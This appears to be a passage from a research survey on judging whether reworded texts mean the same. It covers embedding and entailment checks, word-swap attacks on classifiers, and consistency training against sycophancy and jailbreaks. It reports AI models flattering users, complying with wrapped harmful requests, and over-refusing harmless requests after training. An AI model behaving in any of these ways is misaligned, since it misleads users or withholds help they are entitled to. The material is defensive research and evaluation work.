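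Separate encoding does less harm when the differences are easier to see. The classifier scored 0.72 to 0.77 with separate states and 0.88 to 0.91 with joint states on pairs of questions from a website, some of them duplicates.

### Entailment in both directions

An entailment model takes two statements, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates how likely it is that the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. If F(T) is the set of facts that a text T expresses, then T₁ entails T₂ when

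F(T₂) ⊆ F(T₁).

*Focus On Facts* (2026) gives the example of "A person in an orange shirt reaching up", which entails "A person is reaching up". The second sentence doesn't entail the first because it doesn't mention a shirt. Two texts that entail each other express the same facts, so researchers run the model in both directions and require a high score each time.

In practice, this test can be too strict. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, applied entailment models to 1,000 pairs of correct answers in which one was much longer than the other. One answer might be "It is Paris" and the other a full sentence naming Paris as the French capital. The average score was 0.29 out of 1. Embeddings were too lenient, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 between a correct answer and a version in which only the key fact was wrong.

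Entailment models can also be too lenient. According to *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026), they often treat what somebody said as true and what somebody expected as having happened. They can give a high score to a meaningless sentence because its words match. It is also unclear what it would mean for one question or instruction to entail another, since questions and instructions are neither true nor false, but the model will still produce a score.

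### Asking a language model

A language model used as a judge takes both texts and an instruction that defines what counts as the same, and usually answers yes or no. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, asked GPT-4.1-mini whether two questions make the same assumptions, could replace each other in the same context and could be answered in the same way. Developers can adapt the instruction to their own rule, which is harder to do with an embedding. *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations* (2026) recommends entailment models or language-model judges over embeddings, which treated similar medical concepts as equivalent.

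The quality of the verdict depends heavily on the model. When Deng asked for a direct yes or no on the sentence pairs, Qwen models scored 0.92 with 3 billion parameters and 0.99 with 32 billion. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B scored only about 0.61, although the classifier trained on their internal states had reached about 0.90. Those two models evidently computed something about the pairs that their answers did not reflect.

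Judges can also be inconsistent. If one sentence contradicts another, the second must contradict the first, but in *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), about one in ten of the pairs that language models labeled contradictory did not get that label when the sentences were swapped. Other errors are more obvious. In one of Tran's examples, the judge, Llama-3.3-70B, accepted a rewrite beginning "Why did the capital of France" as having the same meaning as "What is the capital of France".

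### Attacks that changed the meaning

Around 2020, attacks on text classifiers commonly used embedding thresholds to preserve a text's meaning. Two well-known attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, replace words with supposed synonyms until the classifier's output changes. Both require each replacement to have an embedding similar to that of the original word, and TextFooler also checks the embedding of the whole text.

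Morris and colleagues found that the rewritten texts often broke these attacks' own requirements. In one film review, TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling" and a "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". The researchers had ten people rate 100 successful examples for each attack and dataset on whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They set 4 as the lowest acceptable average, but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. Using a grammar checker, they also found that 38% of the rewrites introduced errors.

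Herel and colleagues used five raters and up to 100 examples per test to estimate how many successful attacks change the meaning. They estimated that up to 70% should be discarded. But their results for individual datasets imply that, for TextFooler with its usual encoder, the share ranges from 57% on film reviews to 92% on business reviews.

To find better thresholds, Morris and colleagues had people rate word swaps and whole passages at different levels of similarity. They then required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 for words and 0.98 for passages, and rejected rewrites with new grammar errors. Under these rules, average ratings rose to between 3.94 and 4.18 on the three datasets that people rated, and TextFooler's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15% across five datasets.

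That drop overstates how much of the earlier success was invalid, because strict thresholds also reject harmless rewrites. Herel and colleagues estimated that the original TextFooler could fool a classifier on 41.5% of film reviews without changing their meaning. With the same encoder and the stricter thresholds, the attack succeeded on only 0.3%.

Loose thresholds had also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler's developers had reported that it succeeded more often than GeneticAttack. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same limits, GeneticAttack's did slightly better. Under the strict limits, it succeeded on 12.0% of film reviews, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's.

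The results also depend on what raters are asked. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two sentences "similar" if they share many words, even when the meanings differ. Earlier studies that asked about similarity may therefore have overstated how well attacks preserved meaning.

### A 2026 audit of similarity thresholds

Embedding thresholds are still common in software for AI agents. Frias examined several, including a tool that accepts an answer as correct at a cosine of 0.8 and another that removes a document as redundant at 0.95. A third check, in a production system, tests whether a rewritten instruction is still the same instruction and raises an alarm if the cosine falls below 0.60.

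Frias tested this last check on 56 edits that changed an instruction's meaning and 15 faithful rewrites, and it approved all of them. All 56 edits had a cosine of at least 0.83, far above the alarm level. One that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.9608.

Even with thresholds tuned on the test data, cosine similarity reached a balanced accuracy of less than 0.58. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful edits caught and the share of faithful rewrites approved, so guessing gives 0.5. The cosines were most misleading for edits that weakened "must" to "should" or changed a quantity. They were closer to chance on negations, the edits that embeddings are best known for missing.

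A simple comparison of reversals with paraphrases can make embeddings look worse than they are, since people tend to reverse an instruction by changing a word or two and to paraphrase it by changing most of them. Frias separated the two effects with a two-by-two design that crosses meaning with word overlap. For the instruction about the study drug, the four versions might look like this:

| | Most words shared | Few words shared |
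|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Withhold the study medication from any participant who reports chest tightness | Do not give the trial medicine to anyone whose chest feels tight |
| Opposite meaning | Administer the study drug to any participant who reports chest tightness | Anyone whose chest feels tight should get the trial medicine |

The audit covered two tasks, deciding whether a rewrite kept a constraint and deciding whether two hypotheses were distinct. Each task used ten original texts, which gave ten pairs per cell and 80 in total. Frias tested nine configurations of seven encoders.

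One comparison used only reversals with high word overlap and paraphrases with low overlap, as a naturally written test set would. The AUC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 combinations of configuration and task, meaning that every reversal had a higher cosine than every paraphrase. When Frias compared pairs with similar overlap, the AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. The production system's configuration scored 0.54 on one task and 0.44 on the other, about the same as guessing.

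Among pairs that shared most of their words, the two strongest encoders, bge and mxbai, separated reversals from paraphrases with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90. They did much better than the encoders in Deng's test, perhaps because many of the sentences in that test rearranged the same words, while these reversals introduced a new word, such as "administer".

A single threshold is not enough, even with a good encoder. The best threshold typically differed by about 0.26 between pairs that shared most words and pairs that shared few. At five thresholds taken from real products and recommendations, no configuration had a balanced accuracy above 0.70, and the median was 0.525.

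Frias also tried three repairs, testing each on the production check's original test set and on a second set written separately:

- Replacing the encoder with mxbai gave a balanced accuracy of 0.485 on the first set and 0.433 on the second.
- Taking word overlap into account as well as cosine gave 0.750 and then 0.533. Frias had predicted in advance that this repair would work.
- Using an entailment model instead gave an AUC of 0.83 and then 0.53.

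The second repair failed because the link between wording and meaning was different in the second set. Faithful rewrites had an overlap with their originals of 0.11 to 0.50 in the first set and 0.06 to 0.79 in the second. A team that tested the repair only on its own examples would have thought it worked.

Each cell has only ten pairs, so most individual results are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for bge's AUC of 0.90, for example, runs from 0.73 to 1.00. One annotator labeled all the pairs, and a single language model generated the texts, which were mostly short software and clinical instructions. Frias audited only one deployed system from end to end. These limits matter less for the failure to catch any of the 56 edits, because no edit came near the alarm level. That result may still not apply to other products.

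### What search loses when embeddings notice reversals

Developers could train an encoder to push sentences with reversed meanings apart, but most encoders also have to support search, where texts on the same topic should be close together. Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) measured how much this training harms search in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*. They trained four encoders on 100,000 ordinary search examples, then trained fresh copies on a mixture that included about 24,000 sentences paired with near-copies. Each near-copy added or removed a negation, swapped roles (as in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog") or reversed a spatial relation.

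On search tasks not used in training, a standard score for the top ten results fell by 8–9% for three small encoders and by 40% for a larger one. Negated and spatially reversed sentences moved further from the originals, but the improvement for sentences with swapped roles was less clear.

Ralev and colleagues explain the conflict with a geometric argument. If the embedding e of a phrase must stay close to the embeddings of its parts, x₁ and x₂, it has to be roughly their sum, scaled to length 1:

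e(x₁x₂) ≈ (e(x₁) + e(x₂)) / ‖e(x₁) + e(x₂)‖.

A sum is the same in any order, so the two sentences about the dog would get nearly the same embedding. The researchers conclude that no fixed cosine threshold can separate all such pairs from true paraphrases. They adapted this argument informally from work on models that match images with text, and real encoders may follow the formula only loosely.

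Their training method may also have made the drop in performance larger. The added examples paired each sentence with itself as the matching text, so they did not train the encoders to match different wordings. But Deng found a similar drop after training encoders on real paraphrases. Those encoders reached an AUC of 0.87 to 0.93 on the kind of pairs used in training, but their AUC on duplicate questions fell from 0.81–0.83 to 0.69–0.74, and their correlation with human similarity ratings fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6.

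Both studies suggest using embeddings to find candidates and a second model to compare each candidate with the request. In one of Deng's tests, a program matched sentences to database entries. For some sentences, the database also held a near-copy with a different meaning. Using cosine similarity alone, the program chose the right entry for 47% of these sentences. Combining cosine similarity with a model that read the sentence and the entry together raised this to 90%.

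However, the second model has to suit the task. Ralev and colleagues tested a popular method that matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the results. This method improved search rankings but still gave near-copies high scores. A small neural network trained on the full grid of word-by-word similarities was much better at rejecting them.

### How three projects check their paraphrases

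Anyone who tests a language model on reworded questions has to make sure that the rewording did not change the question. Three recent projects report very different results for this check:

| Source | Edits checked | What counted as the same | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanou and colleagues | Typos and deleted, merged or split words | The correct answer stays the same and no needed information is lost | GPT-5 | 5 failures in 2,400 |
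| Faghih and colleagues | Paraphrases | The questions "ask the exact same thing" | Five people | 92.4–98.0% agreement, depending on the dataset |
| Tran | Many kinds of edit meant to preserve meaning | The message has the same meaning | Llama-3.3-70B | Mean rate of 0.67 |

The 5 failures in Brittlebench, the benchmark by Romanou and colleagues, involved words or symbols that the question depended on. For example, splitting "greater than" can change a question's logic. The result does not cover the benchmark's paraphrases. Three experts rated those separately for quality, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5.

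People may have been stricter than GPT-5 about the typos and other word-level edits. Three experts labeled 840 of these pairs, and their labels matched GPT-5's 94% of the time. If the 840 were among the 2,400, GPT-5 rejected at most five of them, so in nearly all of the disagreements the experts must have rejected a pair that GPT-5 accepted. By the experts' labels, at least 5% of the pairs would then fail, instead of 0.2%.

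Romanou and colleagues also cite an average cosine of 0.962 between original and edited questions as evidence that their edits preserved meaning. Frias's "administer" edit scored almost exactly the same. The two studies used different encoders, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a high cosine alone is weak evidence that an edit preserved meaning.

Faghih and colleagues discarded any paraphrase that had a word overlap of 0.8 or more, that GPT-4.1-mini rejected, or that failed an entailment test in either direction. People then checked about 1,250 pairs. Agreement was lowest on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, at 92.4%. Requiring a second language model to approve each paraphrase raised that figure to about 97.7%. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) similarly combines two language-model judges with entailment tests in both directions.

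The type of edit explains part of the gap between Tran's 67% and Brittlebench's 99.8%. Tran's judge accepted every pair that differed only in formatting, padding or conventions such as the style of quotation marks, and 74% of pairs with word-level edits. Harsher edits to individual characters and added introductions lowered the average. Comparing only word-level edits reduces the gap from about 33 percentage points to 26.

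Some of the remaining 26 points probably comes from how the two studies define "same". Adding an emotional plea to an exam question doesn't change the correct answer, so the edit would pass Brittlebench's test. Tran notes that a judge asked about meaning can reasonably treat the plea as a change to the message. The studies also used different judges and texts, and Tran's word-level edits include some that Brittlebench's check did not, such as swapping "their" for "there". Neither study tested the same edits under both definitions, so the 26 points can't be split among these differences. Tran's figures are also rough, because they come from only six original texts. Tran's judge did distinguish between kinds of edit, accepting only 15% of those that deliberately changed the content.

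Even a few bad paraphrases can affect the results for a model that rarely changes its answer. On GSM8K, Faghih and colleagues measured how often a model's answer to the original question differed from its most common answer across all the wordings. For GPT-4.1-mini, this rate fell from 2.7% with the original filter to 1.4% when GPT-5 also had to approve each paraphrase. For GPT-3.5, the rate stayed at about 13%. Much of GPT-4.1-mini's apparent inconsistency may therefore have come from paraphrases that changed the question, although the stricter filter could also have removed valid paraphrases that were harder to understand.

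## Training and testing language models to ignore irrelevant wording

Developers can train a language model to ignore irrelevant wording without measuring similarity between texts. In consistency training, they make a list of paired prompts that should get the same answer, and train the model to respond to both members of each pair alike. The list replaces the distance and the threshold in the general form of the rule:

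for every listed pair (x, x′), f(x′) should match f(x).

The two prompts in a pair can differ by one remark or by a page of role-play, so the size of the change no longer matters. But the rule covers only the listed pairs, and developers depend on the model to generalize to other prompts.

### Copying the answer to the clean prompt

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) pairs a clean prompt with a wrapped version that makes the same request but adds a cue. To reduce sycophancy, it uses multiple-choice questions as clean prompts and adds a remark that the user prefers a particular wrong answer. To prevent jailbreaks, it uses harmful requests that the model refuses and wraps them in text meant to get around the refusal.

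One of their methods, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), comes from earlier work by James Chua and colleagues. The model first answers the clean prompt. The researchers then train it to give that same answer to the wrapped prompt, by reducing

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | wrapped prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the clean answer. If the answer is a single token to which the model gives a probability of 0.3 after the wrapped prompt, the loss is 1.20. Raising the probability to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.11.

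Because the model generates its own training answers, developers don't need to rewrite a dataset whenever their policy changes or their models improve. Training on outdated answers can also make a model less capable. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. It scored 89.1% when trained on its own answers.

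### Matching the model's internal activity

The other method, activation consistency training (ACT), trains the model to compute about the same activations when it reads a prompt with the cue as without it. These activations make up the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to.

Irpan and colleagues first checked whether this could help. They saved the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on a clean prompt, then substituted them for its activations on the wrapped prompt. The model avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the replacement. Replacing the activations in only one layer gave 65%. The researchers attribute the remaining 14% to factual mistakes or to the model still attending to the cue while generating its answer, which was possible because they replaced activations only for the prompt.

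ACT tries to produce the same effect permanently by reducing

loss = average over t and l of ‖h(t, l, wrapped) − h₀(t, l, clean)‖²,

where t is a token position, l is a layer, h gives the activations of the model in training, and h₀ gives those of the original model. This is a squared L2 distance, but it compares the model's reactions to two prompts and not the prompts themselves. The average covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because matching every position made training unstable. If the cue comes before the question, the shared part is the question.

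### Less sycophancy, fewer jailbreaks and more refusals

Both methods reduced sycophancy in most models. The table shows how often each model avoided the wrong answer that the user suggested, in percent.

| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
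| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |

Accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions changed by less than 2 points with BCT and by at most 2.5 with ACT. The sycophancy figures include some mistakes that the user's suggestion didn't cause, because a model may choose the same wrong answer without the suggestion.

For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues also tested whether the trained models still answered harmless requests that look harmful. The next table gives the percentage of jailbreaks that succeeded on two test sets and the percentage of harmless requests the model answered on two others.

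| Model and training | Jailbreaks: ClearHarm | Jailbreaks: WildguardTest | Harmless: XSTest | Harmless: WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, before | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| with BCT | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| with ACT | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B, before | 76.4 | 55.5 | 93.0 | 97.1 |
| with BCT | 11.0 | 18.4 | 93.0 | 89.4 |
| with ACT | 56.3 | 38.7 | 94.2 | 100.0 |

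BCT stopped nearly all the ClearHarm jailbreaks on Gemini, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. ACT stopped far fewer jailbreaks but caused fewer refusals of harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues say ACT had virtually no effect on harmless requests, although Gemini's XSTest score fell by 8 points. XSTest has only 86 prompts, so that drop means seven more refusals and could be chance.

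These harmless requests look much more suspicious than what most people ask, so the figures overstate how often ordinary users would be refused. Irpan and colleagues also left out the usual remedy of including harmless requests with helpful answers in the training data, which they expect would reduce unnecessary refusals.

### Training on the model's current answers

In BCT, the training answers stay fixed while the model changes. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that models trained this way tend to memorize the wording of the examples. In their alternative, the model in training writes a new answer to the wrapped prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the original model then reads the clean prompt and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that answer. Training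 reduces

δₜ = log p_trained(yₜ | wrapped) − log p_original(yₜ | clean),

with both probabilities also taking into account the answer so far. If the model in training writes "Yes" with probability 0.6 and the frozen copy would have written it with probability 0.1, δ is log 6, or 1.79, and training makes "Yes" less likely.

Across three models, BCT reduced how often the models chose the user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 11.2%, and the new method reduced it to 8.1%. To test resistance to jailbreaks, Han and colleagues trained a separate attacking model against each defended one. According to the paper's abstract, the new method resisted about 99% of attacks and BCT resisted 87%, but the introduction gives 87% as the attacker's success rate against BCT. BCT also lowered one model's score on a set of math problems by 28 points, a loss the new method largely avoided.

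Han and colleagues also used the method in the opposite direction. They included a safety fact in the frozen copy's instructions but not in those of the model being trained, which learned to bring up such facts without a reminder. The formula is the same as for jailbreaks, and only the developers' choice of which prompt to give the frozen copy determines whether the model learns to act as if some text were absent or present.

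### Consistency in other parts of the network

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained models to keep either the attention patterns or the activity inside the MLP the same when a cue appears. On average over five models, matching attention patterns left about 2% of the original sycophancy effect, and matching MLP activity left 19%. Both methods did substantially better than BCT.

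BCT did better when the problem was in the reply rather than in a removable part of the prompt. For example, some Gemma models produce distressed-sounding replies after a user repeatedly rejects their answers. BCT nearly eliminated this behavior, while all three methods that match internal activity made it worse.

Training a model against one failure can also affect another, as Gautam and colleagues measured on Gemma 3 27B. Lower is better in every column of the table, and the sycophancy figures are relative to the untrained model.

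| Trained against | Sycophancy | Jailbreak success | Frustration (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 |
| Sycophancy (MLP version) | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 |
| Jailbreaks (BCT) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Frustration (BCT) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 |

Training a model against frustration raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to stay calm and keep helping under pressure, which is the wrong response to someone pressing for dangerous help.

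The jailbreak row also shows a surprising result: training against jailbreaks did not reduce them. Irpan and colleagues had cut the success rate of ClearHarm jailbreaks on the same model from 76% to 11%. The two teams used different training data, and Gautam and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added parameters. Neither study shows which of these differences matters.

### Who decides which cues are irrelevant

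Consistency training doesn't remove the human judgment that a distance was supposed to capture. Someone still has to decide which prompts belong together.

The remark "I'm an airline pilot" should not change a model's answer to "How many milligrams are in a gram?", but it should change the answer to "Can I take a sedating antihistamine tonight if I'm working tomorrow?", because drowsiness is far more dangerous in a cockpit than in most offices and aviation rules restrict such drugs. If a developer pairs each question with a version that includes the remark and uses both pairs for BCT, the training will teach the model to give pilots the same advice as everyone else. ACT would push the model to process the antihistamine question as though nobody had mentioned flying. The loss can fall as smoothly for the bad pair as for the good one, so it will not reveal the mistake.

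A stated purpose is harder to handle than a profession that changes the medical facts, because the model usually can't check whether the purpose is real. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a film scene in which a scammer tricks a victim. Han and colleagues count the film as an irrelevant wrapper, though a screenwriter might reasonably disagree. They think the model should refuse, as it would refuse to write a script for a real scam.

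*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which the stated purpose should affect the reply. It presents the same task with a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious purpose, and a model should give full help only in the harmless case. A model trained to ignore stated purposes would fail this test. But if stating a harmless purpose always gets more help, people with malicious purposes can get that help by lying.

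Pres and colleagues discuss the objection that their consistency framework only moves the difficulty to choosing the right relation between prompts. They reply that this makes the problem easier, because judging whether two answers are consistent is simpler than writing a good answer, and language models can do much of the judging. The reply is fair when people agree on which answers should match, but it doesn't help with the film scene, where people disagree about whether they should.

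A list of matching pairs also leaves something out. It places no condition on prompts that the developer hasn't listed as related, so giving a pilot and an office worker identical advice costs nothing. To penalize it, the developer has to add a rule of the kind that Pres and colleagues call equivariance, under which a given change in the input requires a corresponding change in the output:

f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)).

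In the antihistamine example, g adds the remark about being a pilot, and g′ adds a warning about flying. Pres and colleagues also warn that a model can satisfy consistency rules by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They recommend combining consistency with ordinary training that rewards helpful, specific answers.

### When the clean answer is wrong

BCT and ACT both assume that the model behaves well on the clean prompt. If it doesn't, the training spreads the bad behavior to the wrapped prompts. To avoid this in their jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues kept only harmful requests that the model refused when asked directly.

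For factual questions, such filtering requires knowing the right answers. BCT can do without them, but then it trains the model to repeat its own mistakes. Gemma 2 2B gets 39% of ordinary MMLU questions wrong. If it did equally badly on the training questions, about four in ten of the answers it learned to repeat would be wrong. Even perfect consistency would only make the model as accurate with the cue as without it.

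A user's remark can also be right when the model is wrong. In Irpan and colleagues' sycophancy pairs and test questions, the user always prefers a wrong answer. A model could therefore do well on the test by learning either to reject bad suggestions or to ignore all suggestions, including valid corrections. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) describes this problem in its title.

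Consistency training may even strengthen a flaw. According to Pres and colleagues, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), by David Africa and Arathi Mani, found that the training can increase sycophancy in models set up for controlled experiments. Measuring consistency alone would not detect this, because a model that always flatters its users is consistent.

### Three tests of rewording

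Several 2026 studies measured how much models change their behavior when only the wording changes, and their results seem to conflict.

Uppaal and colleagues tested 20 models on 115 requests whose purpose was ambiguous, each worded in five ways. An automated grader marked each reply as safe or unsafe. On average across the models, all five replies were safe for 53% of the requests, all five were unsafe for 21%, and the replies were mixed for 25%.

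Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, found no reliable effect of rewording. Their benchmark, ProtectionBench, asks which of two things to deal with first, such as a dog standing safely in shallow water or an e-book reader that has fallen in. Four human raters always chose the object, but models often chose the person or animal. The researchers had one model reword all 285 prompts and kept the 262 versions that two other models accepted. They then compared how often four models chose the person or animal under each wording:

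| Model | Original | Reworded | Change (95% interval), in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 (−6.3 to +0.3) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 (−4.8 to +9.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.1 (−5.6 to +3.8) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 (−22.3 to +9.8) |

Every interval includes zero, but for Jev the data are compatible with a drop of 22 points. Li and colleagues limit their conclusion to the rewrites they tested.

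In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026), the researchers reworded the instructions of model judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. They used five versions of each instruction and measured agreement between the resulting grades with Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If two versions agree on 90% of answers and chance would give 50%, κ is 0.8. If both versions approve 90% of all answers, chance alone gives 82%, and the same 90% agreement yields a κ of only 0.44.

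Repeating identical instructions gave a κ of 0.89, and people who followed the reworded instructions reached 0.80. Rewording lowered the model judges' κ to 0.24 according to the paper's text, though its results table averages 0.40. Rewording sometimes reversed which of two models ranked higher. Judges were more consistent when the question was more concrete, with an average κ of 0.69 for whether an answer followed from the evidence provided, compared with 0.28 for the overall quality of open-ended replies.

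### Why the results differ

The studies asked different questions about stability, as the table shows.

| | Uppaal and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Subasic and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded text | Ambiguous requests near the limit of what is safe | Everyday choices | Instructions for grading |
| Wordings compared | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Randomness in the answers | Default setting for most models | Four answers per wording, averaged | Almost none |
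| What counts as instability | Any difference within a set | A change in the overall rate | Different grades for the same answer |

Counting any difference within a set is the most demanding of these measures. If a model had a 10% chance of replying unsafely to each version, regardless of wording, 41% of sets of five would still contain both safe and unsafe replies. An average, however, can hide changes that cancel out. If a model switched from the dog to the e-book reader on 20 prompts and did the reverse on 20 others, its overall rate would stay the same. Gains and losses mostly canceled out in a similar way in the shifted-image test by Wani and colleagues.

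A model can give different answers to the same prompt because it normally picks its words partly at random. When Li and colleagues asked each original question four times, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi each gave both possible choices on 35% to 38% of the prompts. The tasks differ too much to compare this directly with the 25% of mixed sets in OpenSafeIntent, but some of those mixed sets probably reflect chance. Uppaal and colleagues ran 15 of the 20 models at their default level of randomness and do not report a comparison with repeated identical prompts.

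Subasic and colleagues did make that comparison, so their result is stronger evidence that wording matters. They also kept randomness close to zero. When they raised it to a common setting, repeating the same instructions gave a κ of 0.39, about as low as the table average for rewording.

Some of the rewordings may have changed the task slightly. One version asks whether a response is "understandable", and another asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense but correct explanation could meet the first standard without meeting the second. Annotators scored pairs of instructions on how nearly they required the same task, and the average was 76 out of 100. But people who followed the different versions still agreed with one another far more than the models did, so changes in meaning are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

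Embedding similarity did not predict which pairs of instructions would produce matching grades (r = −0.11). This is weak evidence against embeddings in general, because nearly all the pairs had a similarity between 0.92 and 0.95, and a correlation is hard to detect over such a narrow range.

*SyPS* (2026), which tests how prompts affect sycophancy, includes a related check. A request for an honest opinion should change the reply. On one dataset, such a request lowered the sycophancy rate by 0.196 in its original wording and by 0.182 on average in two paraphrases. On another dataset, the reductions were 0.042 and 0.029. The paraphrases still reduced sycophancy on average on both datasets, but on the second the reduction was almost a third smaller than with the original wording.

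### Tests in which the answer has to change

A model that gives the same reply to every prompt passes any test that only checks whether answers stay the same when the wording changes. A few benchmarks therefore also include changes that should affect the answer.

ProtectionBench has the clearest examples. In one question, a cat jumps from a table toward a thick carpet while a porcelain cup falls toward a tiled floor, so the cup is at greater risk. In a second version, a rubber ball replaces the cat. In a third, the cat falls from a high balcony and the cup falls into a padded box, so the right choice is now the cat. Across ten questions of this third kind, the nine models chose the person or animal in danger 85% to 100% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so every time, but it chose the person or animal 31% of the time on the main questions, where they were at little risk. Its preference for protecting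 living things therefore doesn't come from ignoring the facts altogether. However, a test of only ten questions could easily miss rarer mistakes.

OpenSafeIntent varies the purpose of a request and measures helpfulness as well as safety. A model that refuses everything is safe on all three versions of a task, so Uppaal and colleagues also calculate

utility = safety × helpfulness,

where safety is 0 or 1 and helpfulness runs from 0 to 1. Constant refusal would score close to zero. GPT-5.4 had the highest average, 0.56, and the mean over all 20 models was 0.42. These averages include malicious requests, for which a safe reply can offer little help. On the less useful of each task's harmless and ambiguous versions, GPT-5.4 scored 0.62 and the average model 0.44.

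Keeping the answer general was not a reliable compromise for ambiguous requests. The grader rated 58% of general replies unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. It rated only 19% unsafe when the model first turned the request into a safer task and then gave concrete help with that task. However, the grader is imprecise on these cases. On a harm scale from 0 to 3, its ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.78 points, while a single person's differed by 0.56.

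*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) applies both kinds of test to model judges. It paraphrases an answer, which should not change the judge's verdict, and it also rewrites the answer so that the correct verdict is reversed. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on two safety benchmarks, averaged over four judges.

| Change to the answer | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
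|---|---|---|
| None (repeated as it was) | 68 | 83 |
| Paraphrased | 72 | 58 |
| Rewritten to reverse the verdict | 63 | 50 |

On HarmBench, the judges were wrong about as often on exact repeats as on paraphrases, so paraphrasing did no visible harm. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing lowered the score by 25 points, and the judges gave the correct verdict on only half of the reversed answers. These percentages are rough because each benchmark contributed only about ten original answers. A judge that is wrong about both an answer and its paraphrase also counts as failing the paraphrase test, even though its verdict never changed.

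## Defining allowed changes without a single distance

Consistency training lists pairs of prompts that should get the same answer, so it doesn't need to measure the distance between them. Researchers have also defined allowed changes by having people judge every input, listing permitted kinds of change, collecting judgments about pairs of inputs, or accepting any change that leaves a practical outcome the same.

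### Letting people judge every picture

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle. Brown and Olsson (2018) explain in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* that they chose the task of telling birds from bicycles because people find it very easy, while all known machine-learning methods struggled with it under attack.

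A defender submits a classifier that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". It may abstain on any attacker's picture and on up to 20% of a private set of ordinary pictures, but one confident mistake breaks it. Attackers receive the code and the trained model. At least three people judge each attacker's picture, which counts only if all of them are certain that it shows a bird and no bicycle, or a bicycle and no bird. The object must also be complete, unobstructed and large in the frame. Defenders can appeal to a review board, and the first defense to survive 90 days wins half the prize pool.

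These rules need no reference picture and no threshold. The judges act as the oracle, so a bird edited into a bicycle counts as a bicycle, and a defender gets no credit for the invariance errors that Tramèr and colleagues found. However, the contest excludes every picture on which the judges hesitate.

The organizers began with a warm-up against three fixed attacks. According to the contest's code repository, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, an ordinary network scored 92.2% on shifted and rotated pictures but only 1.6% and 4.0% on the other two attacks. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a classifier that scored 100% on all three. (These scores cover the 80% of pictures on which each classifier was most confident.)

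Stopping a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a defense works. Brown and colleagues had themselves written a trivial defense that stopped two of the three attacks by adding random noise to the picture and rounding the classifier's output to 0 or 1. The full contest, in which attackers could respond to each defense, appears never to have started. The repository's front page still describes it as in preparation, and the project's listing on Good First Issue, *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, dates the last code change to September 2020.

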